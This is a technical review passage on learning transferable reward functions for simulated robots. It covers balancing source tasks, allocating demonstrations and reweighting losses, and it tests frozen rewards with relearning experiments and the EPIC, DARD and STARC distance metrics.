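The factor of 9 could have several causes. Source 1 might have supplied nine times as many demonstrations to a pooled data set. Its errors might be three times as large numerically, perhaps because its robot moves faster. Source 1 might also be a harder task, where the learner stays far from the expert and keeps producing large corrections long after learning on the other source has settled.

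TraIRL's formulas average within each source, which removes the effect of unequal data. However, its algorithm draws runs uniformly from one shared buffer, so unequal numbers of runs could still matter in practice. Neither averaging nor equal sampling corrects for differences in scale or difficulty between tasks. In language models, *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that one task's gradients were up to about 5.7 times as large as the others', even when training sampled every task with equal probability. This acts like a learning rate 5.7 times as high for that task, so lowering the overall learning rate to keep training stable leaves the other tasks undertrained.

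Research on multi-task learning has focused on a related problem, in which two tasks push the same weight in opposite directions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning* that differences in how strongly the tasks push may matter more. In the example, the sources disagree about w regardless of the factors, but this does no harm until one source outweighs the other.

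### What TraIRL's own tests say about balance

Gui and Doshi list imbalance among the source tasks as a limitation of TraIRL, warning that it can make the abstraction overfit to one source. They didn't measure this effect, though. They used 50 expert runs from every source and never varied the sources' shares of the data or their weights.

Gui and Doshi's largest experiment used ten Ant sources, six with two legs disabled and four with three. The targets had one leg disabled or none. TraIRL's reward earned 87 to 94 per cent of the expert's return on these targets, compared with 87 and 88 per cent on the targets in the two-source experiment. They conclude that rewards become more transferable as sources are added, but the experiment can't show this because the targets changed too. The old targets became sources, and the new ones had more working legs. A fair test would keep the targets and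 the total number of demonstrations fixed and vary only the number of sources.

The comparison with other methods has another problem. For both I2L and AIRL-ME, the returns on the two original sources are the same, to two decimal places, in the ten-source experiment as in the two-source experiment. Retraining on eight more sources would normally change them.

The ten-source results offer some indirect evidence about balance. TraIRL's returns on the two original sources rose slightly, from 2,714 to 2,845 and from 2,937 to 2,990, so adding eight sources didn't reduce performance on them. After subtracting the 1,000 or so that an Ant earns by standing still, TraIRL reached 55 to 63 per cent of the expert's return on the one-legged Ants, against 69 to 92 per cent on the two-legged ones. One would expect this gap if the easier majority dominated the shared reward. But I2L also did worse on the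 one-legged Ants, so they may simply be harder to train.

### Overfitting to all the sources together

A reward can also be balanced across its source tasks and still overfit to them as a group. Gui and Doshi showed this on the Half Cheetah by varying the weight of the penalty on the slope of TraIRL's discriminator.

| Penalty weight | Rear disabled (source) | Front disabled (source) | Both legs working (target) |
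|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,646 | 4,602 | 3,228 |
| 5 | 4,499 | 4,314 | 3,989 |
| 10 | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
| 100 | 173 | 156 | 150 |

Reducing the weight from 10 to 1 raised both source returns by about 5 per cent but cut the target return by 45 per cent. A lower weight constrains the discriminator less, so it can react sharply to small differences between experts and learners, including differences that exist only in the source tasks. At a weight of 100, the discriminator can hardly react to any differences, and the robot doesn't learn to run.

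Returns on both source tasks rose together, so this overfitting would not show up as imbalance. With imbalance, one source task should be close to its single-source return and another well below its own.

Replacing TraIRL's reward learning with AIRL, while keeping the abstraction, lowered returns on the two Ant targets by 22 and 12 per cent. Gui and Doshi say that this variant and the one with successor features both fit the sources more closely than TraIRL does. Their results support this on average for successor features, but not for the AIRL variant, whose return was 30 higher than TraIRL's on one source and 134 lower on the other. Gui and Doshi attribute TraIRL's better transfer to its separate reward network, which is plausible because the AIRL variant lacks one.

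Gui and Doshi don't say how they chose their settings. Judged by source returns alone, the best weight in the penalty table is 1. The published weight of 10 gave the best target return, as did the published weight on the VAE's information charge. If they selected these settings by target return, the true target reward influenced the result, and 5,835 is the best of several attempts. Ten is a common default for this kind of penalty, which counts in their favour, but they used 0.1 for the assistive feeding tasks, so they did some tuning.

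The table and text disagree on the target return at the published information penalty of 0.1, which makes it less clear how much the settings matter. The table gives 5,835, while the text gives 4,746, the figure from the February 2025 version. The neighbouring settings in the table, 0.05 and 0.25, gave 4,541 and 4,548, which are close to 4,746 but well below 5,835. Perhaps Gui and Doshi reran only the final setting after changing the reward network. If so, the table mixes results from two versions of the method, and the real fall in return from weakening the penalty would be nearer 32 per cent than 45.

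With several source tasks, an engineer can choose settings without using the target task, for example by leaving out each source in turn, learning the reward from the rest and testing it on the one left out. This method needs at least three sources, because with two, each reward would be learned from only one.

### Spending demonstrations where they add information

If nine of ten source tasks are near copies, giving every source the same number of demonstrations devotes 90 per cent of them to nearly the same task. An alternative is to choose each new source after examining the previous demonstrations.

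Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who also developed AIRL-ME, choose the environment in which the current reward estimate is likely to do worst. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample many rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations so far.
2. In each candidate environment, find the single policy that loses least on average, compared with the best policy for each sampled reward.
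3. Pick the environment where even that policy loses most.
4. Ask the expert for a demonstration there.

In their example, an expert in a maze walks to the nearest of three goals. Repeated demonstrations in the same maze would reveal only that goal. The method found all three goals from three demonstrations by moving the walls between rounds.

Villin and colleagues instead measure information directly. They give each set of dynamics P a matrix H_P. For any direction v in the space of rewards, vᵀH_P v measures how strongly the expert's behaviour under P responds to a change of reward along v. It is zero for potential shaping. Adding up the matrices for the demonstrations so far gives H, and the *information gain* of P is

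g(P) = the largest value of vᵀH_P v / vᵀHv over all directions v that the available sources can reveal.

The gain is high when behaviour under P depends on a part of the reward that past demonstrations leave uncertain. Transfer to P is then risky, because an error in that part would change what the robot does. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is reasonably accurate, the loss under P is at most g(P) times a factor that grows slowly with the number of demonstrations. Collecting the next demonstration under the dynamics with the largest gain therefore targets the case where this bound is weakest.

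The method needs a rough estimate of the reward to compute the gain, so it begins with a warm-up that cycles through all the sources equally. After the warm-up, the bound on its loss depends on how many independent directions in the reward the sources can reveal, rather than on the number of sources. Under equal allocation, the bound grows in proportion to the number of sources, even if many are redundant.

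For target tasks outside the list, the remaining error comes from directions that matter for those tasks but that no source task reveals. Reducing this error requires adding a different source task rather than rebalancing demonstrations among the existing ones.

Villin and colleagues experimented on small random tasks with 20 states and five actions. Ten dynamics were available, and the researchers used principal angles to control the differences between them. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics, shown here multiplied by 100.

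| How the demonstrations were allocated | Evenly diverse sources | Unevenly diverse sources |
|---|---|---|
| By information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| By information gain after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| By environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Equally | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| All to one source | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the sources all differed from one another to a similar degree, equal allocation was 10 per cent worse than the best method. It was 55 per cent worse in the uneven sets, where some sources resembled others and some were isolated. In those sets, the information-based method allocated most of its budget to the most isolated source and to five sources that transferred well to the rest.

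The warm-up, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse. Villin and colleagues could not compute how long it should last, so they gave it a third of the budget. It worsened results more in a test with 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, 20 demonstrations did as well as 100 allocated equally, while the version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60.

In the mazes, the information-based method often chose layouts in which the expert could not reach any goal. A maximum-entropy expert wanders at random when it has nothing to gain, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. Environment design would rarely choose such a maze, because every policy does equally well in it. Environment design is probably safer for human demonstrators, since a person in an unsolvable maze may well stop or search systematically instead of wandering at random.

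Unequal allocation is harmless in these experiments because one reward explains every expert exactly. Extra demonstrations from one source make the estimate more precise in some directions without biasing it in others. In the invented example about leaning, no single reward fits both experts exactly, so extra data from one source shifts the estimate. A robot engineer who allocates demonstrations by information gain should therefore average the loss within each source, so that a source demonstrated more often doesn't automatically count for more.

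### Coverage that sources can share

One source task can also provide information that another lacks. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines this for many tasks that share an environment but have different rewards. It assumes that the tasks' policies are mixtures of a few common patterns. Suppose commuters differ only in how they weigh speed against comfort. The method can then predict how a commuter would act at a station they never use, provided that other commuters' choices there reveal the effects of both speed and comfort.

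A number, c₀, expresses this condition. Let Δ be a possible error in the estimated policies, with a block Δᵢₛ for task i in state s, and let dᵢₛ be the share of the data from that task and state. Then

c₀ = the smallest possible value of Σ dᵢₛ‖Δᵢₛ‖² / ‖Δ‖².

The minimum runs over the errors that fit the assumed patterns and that the estimation method could plausibly make. If c₀ is zero, at least one of these errors has no effect on the observed data, so more data of the same kind will not reveal it. If c₀ is positive, the tasks together can reveal every such error, even though each task alone misses some.

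An experiment tested whether it matters which observations are missing or only how many. In certain states, it deleted observations from the tasks that were most informative about one chosen pattern. In control states, it deleted equal numbers without targeting that pattern. Errors grew with the number of targeted deletions, mainly along the chosen pattern, and by more than in the controls. An engineer who discards runs to balance a data set could accidentally cause similar errors if only those runs revealed some part of the reward.

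With 128 tasks, the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.88 in driving, 0.53 in navigation and 0.78 in recommendation, measured in states that the task itself never visited. Fitting each task separately with the same way of computing rewards gave 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18. Pooling all the data as if every task had the same reward did poorly on all three problems. None of these problems involves a robot, and the theory covers only finite tasks. The condition is still useful for checking a robot data set, because it focuses the check on what would be lost without a source's runs rather than on how many runs there are.

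### Reweighting and training for the worst source

If one source task dominates, the obvious fix is to reweight the losses. In the leaning example, dividing each loss by its own factor gives w = 0. On a real robot, nobody knows the right factors, so methods have to estimate them during training.

One approach gives more weight to the source that currently has the larger loss. *RoME* (2025), which predicts solutions to optimisation problems, makes each group's weight proportional to exp(η × loss), where η controls how sharply the weights respond. In the example, the losses at w = 0.8 are 0.36 for source 1 and 3.24 for source 2. With η = 1, source 2 receives 95 per cent of the weight, which pulls w back towards source 2's experts.

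Taken to its limit, this becomes *worst-source training*, which minimises the largest loss instead of the sum. In the example it gives w = 0.5, where both losses are 2.25. This value of w is better than 0.8 but still not 0, because the method compares raw losses that are on different scales. A source with noisy demonstrations causes a similar problem, since its loss stays high whatever reward is learned. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, warn that the method can focus on the source with the largest loss even when the behaviour in that source has little to do with the goal.

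Worst-source training also covers only a limited range of targets. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that it prepares a model for targets that are mixtures of the sources. An intact Half Cheetah is not a mixture of two damaged ones, since it visits states that neither of them can reach.

Balancing tasks is harder in reinforcement learning because the data change as the policy learns. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (2025), on sorting packages in a warehouse, argues that gradual reweighting may do badly under these changes because the group that needs help now may not need it later. TraIRL's learners also keep changing along with the reward.

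The closest experiment on learned rewards used language models. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trained reward models to withstand shifts in their data up to a chosen size. Accuracy improved as that size increased to 0.2, then fell at larger sizes because preparing for every large shift left less capacity for the likely ones. A moderate correction may also work best for robots, but this experiment doesn't establish the right size for them.

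### Penalising a reward that suits the sources unequally

Ovinnikov and colleagues keep the sources separate and add a penalty that discourages features whose meaning changes from one source to another. They multiply the learned reward by a number ψ, fixed at 1, and ask whether a slightly different ψ would fit a given source better. If so, the reward is too strong or too weak for that source. The quantity to minimise is

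the sum over sources of: loss + λ × (rate of change of the loss with ψ, at ψ = 1)².

For maximum-entropy IRL with several features, each feature has its own ψ, and the penalty is the squared difference between the expert's average features and the learner's. If one expert leans left and another leans right, squaring keeps the opposite errors from cancelling, so the penalty pushes the network to stop using lean as a feature. The network keeps speed because learners in both sources can match their experts on it. It also keeps any habit that all the experts share, so the penalty can't replace well-chosen sources.

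In the most direct test, experts crossed a small grid from one corner to the opposite one by three routes, with a different number of demonstrations for each. The figure's caption gives the numbers as 400, 25 and 3, but the text gives 40, 10 and 1. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL overfitted to the demonstrated paths. With the penalty, the reward reflected all three routes, and more so as λ rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged this by inspecting maps of the reward and reported no scores.

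They then tested the penalty on simulated robots, using ten expert runs per robot with random noise added to some of the actions. After learning a reward with AIRL, they changed the masses of the robot's parts and trained a policy from scratch. Their comparison included a smoothness penalty of the same general type as TraIRL's slope penalty.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
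|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

On every robot, the invariance penalty performed better than no penalty. Its advantage over the smoothness penalty is less certain, because the two were about equal on the Hopper and the Half Cheetah, and on the Ant the spread in results was larger than the difference between them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from restraining the discriminator in any reasonable way, which TraIRL already does.

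Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose λ separately for each robot, using the results of the retrained policies. They say the method's main limitation is that λ depends on the data and environment. They tried four non-zero strengths for the invariance penalty and two for the smoothness penalty, which gave the invariance penalty more chances to do well. The invariance penalty did not significantly change returns while the reward was still being learned, so source returns would not have helped an engineer choose λ.

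The robot experiments didn't vary how much data each source contributed, so the grid is the only one of these tests that combines inverse reinforcement learning with deliberately unequal sources. An engineer could easily run the same test with TraIRL by splitting 100 Half Cheetah runs 50–50, 90–10 and 10–90 between the two damaged robots, then measuring the return on the intact robot with and without each correction.

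## Testing a frozen reward in changed conditions

A learned reward can be accurate on nearly all the data an engineer has and still train a robot to do the wrong thing. The data come from experts and from the policies that trained alongside the reward. A new policy does its own exploring, and its learning algorithm pushes it towards the states the frozen reward scores highest. If the reward is wrongly high in some states, the policy tends to end up in them. Training the policy therefore changes which states the robot visits, which is a form of *distribution shift*.

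### Low average error, high loss

Suppose a simulated runner can settle into any of three ways of moving, and the learned reward is wrong about only one of them.

| Way of moving | Share of the data | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Shuffling | 9.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Sliding on its back | 0.1% | 0 | 8 |

The average error is 0.001 × 8 = 0.008 per step, and the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.98. A held-out test set from the same runs would confirm both figures. But a policy trained on this reward learns to slide on its back and loses the 5 units per step that running would have earned. Adding demonstrations of running would lower the average error further without changing the score for sliding.

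Changed dynamics can expose a fault like this. If a disabled leg keeps the source robot from rolling over, policies trained on that robot never learn to slide, and the reward seems sound. A robot with four working legs may learn to slide early in training.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees a low loss in policy performance. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward with that error to still produce a poor policy. They also show that similar problems persist when training penalises the new policy for straying from a reference policy.

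A short argument shows why both halves hold when states and actions are finite. Let e be the average error, and suppose every combination of state and action makes up at least a share d of the data. The errors at all the combinations then add up to at most e/d. A policy can look better than the true best one only because of those errors, so

loss per step ≤ e/d.

In the example, e/d is 0.008/0.001 = 8, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 5 units anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the average error would have to fall to 0.001, an eighth of its current value.

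A learned reward can have a small average error on a data set and still make a poor policy optimal. This happens if the policy stays within states that make up a small share ε of the data, and the learned reward gives those states the highest true reward found anywhere but is correct in all others. The average error is then at most ε times the range of the true reward. There are usually many such policies for a robot with continuous joint angles, because any data set covers only a tiny part of its state space.

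### The relearning test

Since a held-out test set can't reveal this fault, the most direct check is to train a new policy and see what it does. The *relearning test* has six steps:

1. Freeze the reward, including the encoder and any running averages that scale its inputs.
2. Start a policy from random weights, with a random seed that played no part in learning the reward.
3. Train it on the frozen reward alone.
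4. Continue for longer than the reward learning lasted, saving the policy at intervals.
5. Score every saved policy by its true return, and record its return under the learned reward too.
6. Repeat with several policies per reward, and with several rewards from separate runs of the reward learning.

The policy in step 2 has to be new because, as Glazer and colleagues found, the old policy may behave well even when the reward can't be used to train another.

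Repeating both reward learning and policy training separates variation between rewards from variation between policies trained on the same reward. If five policies trained on one reward perform very differently, the policy training is unstable or the reward gives weak guidance. If average performance differs widely from one reward to the next, the reward learning is unreliable. The sample size for this second comparison is the number of rewards, so fifty policies trained on ten rewards provide a sample of ten.

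As before, the true return in step 5 means little unless it is compared with the return of a policy trained on the true reward and the return of a robot that does nothing.

### When relearning fails

In 2023, most studies of reward learning still judged a reward by the policy trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, examined what that practice missed. They learned rewards from preferences instead of demonstrations. A simulated labeller compared pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the reward network learned to give the preferred clip the higher total reward.

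On the Half Cheetah, the researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. The settings included totals of 1 million and 8 million training steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. When the original policy trained longer, it earned a higher true return, but the new policies earned a lower one.

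McKinney and colleagues suspect that the mix of training data caused this. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon ran well, so nearly all the labelled clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from poor to good. A reward trained on the narrower data may distinguish good running from slightly better running, yet give an untrained policy no useful guidance. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the effect did not appear in a small grid task.

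The same concern applies to demonstrations, which show good behaviour almost by definition. IRL methods add runs from their own learners, including clumsy early ones, but clumsy runs become rarer as the learners improve.

Averaging several reward networks also helped. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separated an inside room, where the agent earned reward, from an outside one. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the data included little from the outside. Some policies relearned from a single reward network did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero, because the network had accidentally given some outside cells high scores. Averaging five networks, each trained on a different resample of the data, largely removed these errors, since the networks rarely overrated the same cells. All the new policies then did at least as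 well as the originals. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policies, so the usual evaluation would have shown no benefit.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) report a newer, more encouraging result in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They use preferences to learn a correction to a flawed hand-written reward. New policies trained on the repaired reward with different seeds performed reliably. Training for longer maintained or improved true returns in two tasks, controlling self-driving cars on a highway and setting pandemic restrictions, but performance eventually deteriorated in a third, giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient.

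The insulin task has the longest episodes, at 5,760 steps compared with 300 and 192 for the other tasks, so small errors in its reward have more time to add up. One case isn't enough to establish that as the cause. Because these tests kept the environment fixed, they show how well the rewards withstand longer training, not how well they transfer. They still justify step 4 of the test, since an engineer who stopped at the original training length would have approved the insulin reward.

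### Start and goal positions outside the training range

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested frozen rewards in new conditions and compared them with reused policies. They argue that maximum-entropy IRL tends to give high scores along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low scores elsewhere, so a robot that starts away from those paths gets no guidance.

Their method, BC-IRL, changes the objective used to learn the reward. In each round, it updates the policy by one step on the current reward, then measures the squared difference between the new policy's actions and the expert's in states the expert visited. It differentiates through the policy update to find how the reward should change to reduce that difference. The policy explores between updates, so the reward also has to guide it in states that no expert visited. BC-IRL needs a learning algorithm whose updates depend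 directly on the reward, so it works with PPO but not SAC.

In the simplest test, a point on a plane had to reach the centre, and the four demonstrations started from the corners. New policies then started from places the demonstrations had not covered. After 5 million steps, policies trained on the BC-IRL reward had an average error (squared distance from the goal) of 0.04, compared with 0.53 for AIRL and 1.04 for f-IRL. AIRL's error varied widely across its three seeds, but fell to 0.08 after 15 million steps. Its reward therefore peaked in roughly the right place, but gave too little guidance for a policy to find that peak quickly.

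Adding an obstacle made the results much less clear. The policy trained alongside BC-IRL's reward finished at 0.08, but new policies trained on that reward averaged 0.62 from the original starts and 0.79 from new ones, each with an error of about 0.6. On some seeds, the new policies failed to relearn the task. Exact maximum-entropy IRL scored 0.83 from the new starts, so BC-IRL had no clear advantage from those starts.

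The main experiment used a simulated Fetch robot, whose seven-joint arm had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal in 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube 20 cm wide. The tests placed goals in cubes 25, 40 and 55 cm wide that contained the original cube. A further set of tests excluded goals inside the original cube. The table gives success rates.

| Test goals | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Reused BC-IRL policy | Reused AIRL policy | Reused GAIL policy |
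|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm cube | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 40 cm cube | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 55 cm cube | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 55 cm cube, training region excluded | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The smallest cube hardly tests transfer, because every goal in it lies within 9 cm of the training cube and an arm that went to the nearest training position would succeed. In the 55 cm cube, about 95 per cent of the goals lie outside the training range. There, reusing the BC-IRL reward gave a success rate 28 percentage points higher than reusing the policy learned with it, although the reward's success rate varied by 16 points across three seeds.

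On the hardest goals, AIRL's reward did no better than its policy, so transferring a reward isn't always better than transferring a policy. An appendix gives the reward's result in the 55 cm cube as 0.38 instead of 0.34, which would make the two equal. The comparison also favours rewards, because the new policies learned from them were trained in the test conditions and the reused policies were not.

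Szot and colleagues also continued training the old policy on the frozen reward. For BC-IRL, this worked about as well as training a new policy. For AIRL, when goals came from the part of the 25 cm cube outside the training region, the old policy succeeded 5 per cent of the time after further training, while new policies succeeded every time. An engineer who fine-tunes an old policy to save computing time may therefore reject a usable reward.

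These experiments changed the robot's start and goal positions. Its dynamics stayed the same, so the results add to those of the disabled-leg tests but do not replace them.

### Correlation with the true reward

Relearning is slow, but several faster checks compare the learned reward directly with the true one on a set of *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

The simplest check is the correlation between the two rewards, but it does not allow for the harmless changes that potential shaping makes. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) compared the true reward with a shaped copy in a simulated task of navigating among bouncing balls. The shaped copy trained even better policies, yet the paper's figures imply that its correlation with the true reward was only about 0.18. That is no higher than the correlation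 Glazer and colleagues found for a reward that could not train a policy at all.

Comparing total returns over whole episodes avoids this problem only if all episodes start in the same state and either run indefinitely or end in the same final state. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that when starting states vary, shaping can change the correlation between returns to almost any value.

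Both kinds of correlation also depend on which transitions the engineer tests. In the sliding robot example, the correlation is 0.98 on the original data but would be −0.11 on a test set containing the three ways of moving in equal parts.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) to remove shaping before comparing rewards. For each reward R, let m(s) be its average over random actions and random next states from state s, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. EPIC replaces the reward for a transition from s to s′ with

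R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

If shaping raises a state's potential, it also changes that state's average by a matching amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that always lead to the same best policy and 1 for exact opposites.

The cart example from the section on source tasks shows how the choice of test transitions can affect a comparison of rewards. The cart's true reward is 1 for each step at the dock, and the shaped table gives 0.9 for pressing green. EPIC's adjustment changes the true reward to 0.45 for arriving at the dock and −0.45 for arriving at the yard, and it changes the shaped table to 0.45 for green and −0.45 for red.

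| Transitions in the test set | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring, where green leads to the dock | 1 | 0 |
| Every combination of place, button and destination | 0 | 0.71 |
| Swapped wiring, where green leads to the yard | −1 | 1 |

An engineer who tests the shaped table only on source transitions would conclude that it is perfect, even though it is as wrong as possible on target transitions.

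EPIC comes with a guarantee that covers new dynamics. For tasks with finite states and actions, training on the learned reward instead of the true one costs at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where K says how well the test set covers what the robot will do. No transition may occur more than K times as often under either reward's best policy as it does in the test set. For the sliding robot, K is at least 1,000. For the rewired cart tested on the original wiring, no K is large enough, because the test set contains none of the transitions the cart now makes, so the guarantee does not apply.

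Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a reward called Mirage. In their task, a point has to move around a wall in a maze to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot that is beyond the wall but off the route to the goal. Near that spot, Mirage gives a higher reward than it does at the goal. They compared Mirage with other rewards using transitions from random actions, from an expert and from a mixture of the two, then trained new policies in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

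| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
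| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Mirage looks perfect on expert transitions. On random transitions, it still looks better than the reward learned from labels, even though that reward trained a good policy. Its flaw shows up only on a mixture of the two, because the expert gets past the wall and the random actions then lead away from the goal.

Distances measured in the original maze correctly predicted which rewards would work after the wall moved, except for the Mirage reward. AIRL's rewards had already failed in the original maze, although the policies trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1 there. Training a new policy on these rewards in the original maze would have been enough to reveal the failure.

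### DARD and STARC

EPIC's averages pair each state with random next states, most of which the robot could never reach in one step. A learned reward has no training data for these impossible transitions, so its scores for them are arbitrary. On Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward learned from labels with one learned from preferences. New policies trained on them achieved returns of 82.3 and 32.8, respectively. EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order, placing the one learned from labels farther from the true reward (0.182) than the one learned from preferences (0.165).

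Their alternative, the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD), uses a model of the dynamics to average over next states that the robot can reach or nearly reach. It ranked the rewards correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064. DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar after the test, so for transfer an engineer needs a model of the target as well as the source. It also works badly when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then outweighs the differences. Wulfe and colleagues warn that this happens in robotics with short time steps and smooth rewards. They do not prove a bound on the loss.

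*Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC) does provide one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use a value function V, the expected future reward under some fixed policy such as random action, and replace the reward for taking action a in state s with

the average over next states s′ of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

STARC adjusts both rewards to remove shaping and any differences that average out over an action's possible outcomes. If a push sends an object left or right with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either outcome is equivalent to a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right, but EPIC treats the two rewards as different. STARC then rescales the adjusted rewards and measures the distance between them.

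For finite tasks, a small STARC distance guarantees that choosing between two policies by the learned reward loses little true return, relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. A large distance guarantees that the learned reward badly misranks some pair of policies. EPIC provides no such lower bound on the loss, and its upper bound depends on the size of the reward values rather than on how much return a policy can gain or lose in the task.

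In 49,152 comparisons on random tasks with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between reward distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. All three are useful for screening, but none is accurate enough to replace relearning. On the continuous Reacher task, STARC ranked four rewards in the expected order, but its distance for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90 when it should have been 0. Noise in the estimates inflates the distance, so on a robot STARC can be used to rank rewards but not to confirm that a particular reward is correct.

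STARC's guarantee holds only for the dynamics used to calculate the distance, and Skalse and colleagues advise using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be deployed. In the cart example, the DARD and STARC distances are both zero with the original wiring and at their maximum with the swapped wiring.

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) present a method that addresses missing transition data, which they show disrupts EPIC. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 possible transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time makes fewer than 400 of them. In an eight-state example, they applied random shaping 1,000 times and recorded EPIC's adjusted reward for one transition, which shaping should not change. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with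 77 per cent missing.

*Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD) averages mainly over transitions that follow one another in the data, and adds terms to cancel the remaining shaping. It also avoids STARC's value function, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in large tasks. One of the main tests of SRRD was whether rewards from the same agent were closer together than rewards from different agents. This test supports using SRRD to compare rewards on sparse data, but it doesn't show how well the distance predicts a new policy's return under changed dynamics.

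### Checks without a true reward

Computing any of these distances requires the true reward, which exists in simulation but seldom on a real robot. Gleave and colleagues suggest instead comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data. As with rewards learned from different seeds, agreement between them is encouraging but doesn't rule out a shared bias.

Researchers can also alter the inputs by hand and record how the reward changes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applies this test to a reward trained on a grid where the agent had to reach and cover a goal block. Removing the block from the image raised the reward to about 1, as if the agent had succeeded, because the network had learned to reward the absence of a visible goal.

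Michaud and colleagues then trained policies on this reward in a grid with two goal blocks, one of which always stayed visible. The reward's outputs changed completely, to about 0 at a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. Yet the policies did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else. A suspicious response is therefore a reason to test further, but it doesn't prove that transfer will fail. They point out that this reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that destroyed the goals.

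### A test plan

The cheap checks belong first because they can rule out a bad reward before anyone spends days training policies on it.

1. Alter the inputs by hand. A runner's reward should respond to forward speed. If it doesn't, the engineer should return to the reward learning. If it also responds strongly to leg angles, the target tests should include gaits with different ones.
2. Measure a reward distance on a mixture of expert and random transitions from the sources, then on random transitions from the target, which need no demonstrations. A large distance on both sets suggests that the reward learning failed. A small distance on the sources and a large one on the target suggests that the sources left part of the reward undetermined, so a different source task will help more than extra data from the same ones. Two small distances only justify moving on, since the test set may have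 missed a false peak.
3. Run the relearning test on the source tasks. If new policies do much worse than those that trained alongside the reward, it isn't ready for any target. More varied data or an average of several reward networks may help.
4. Train a policy on the true reward in the target. If this fails as well, the learning algorithm or its budget is at fault, and a poor result with the learned reward would mean little.
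5. Run the relearning test in the target, beginning with a small change of conditions and increasing it. The point where returns collapse shows how far the reward can be trusted. Success under a small change may mean only that the old behaviour still works, so a reused source policy should serve as a comparison.
6. Continue training to about three times the original length and compare the two returns.

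The last step can separate a reward that guides poorly from one that is wrong.

| Learned return | True return | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises slowly | Rises slowly | The reward peaks in the right place but gives little guidance on the way, like AIRL's in the point task |
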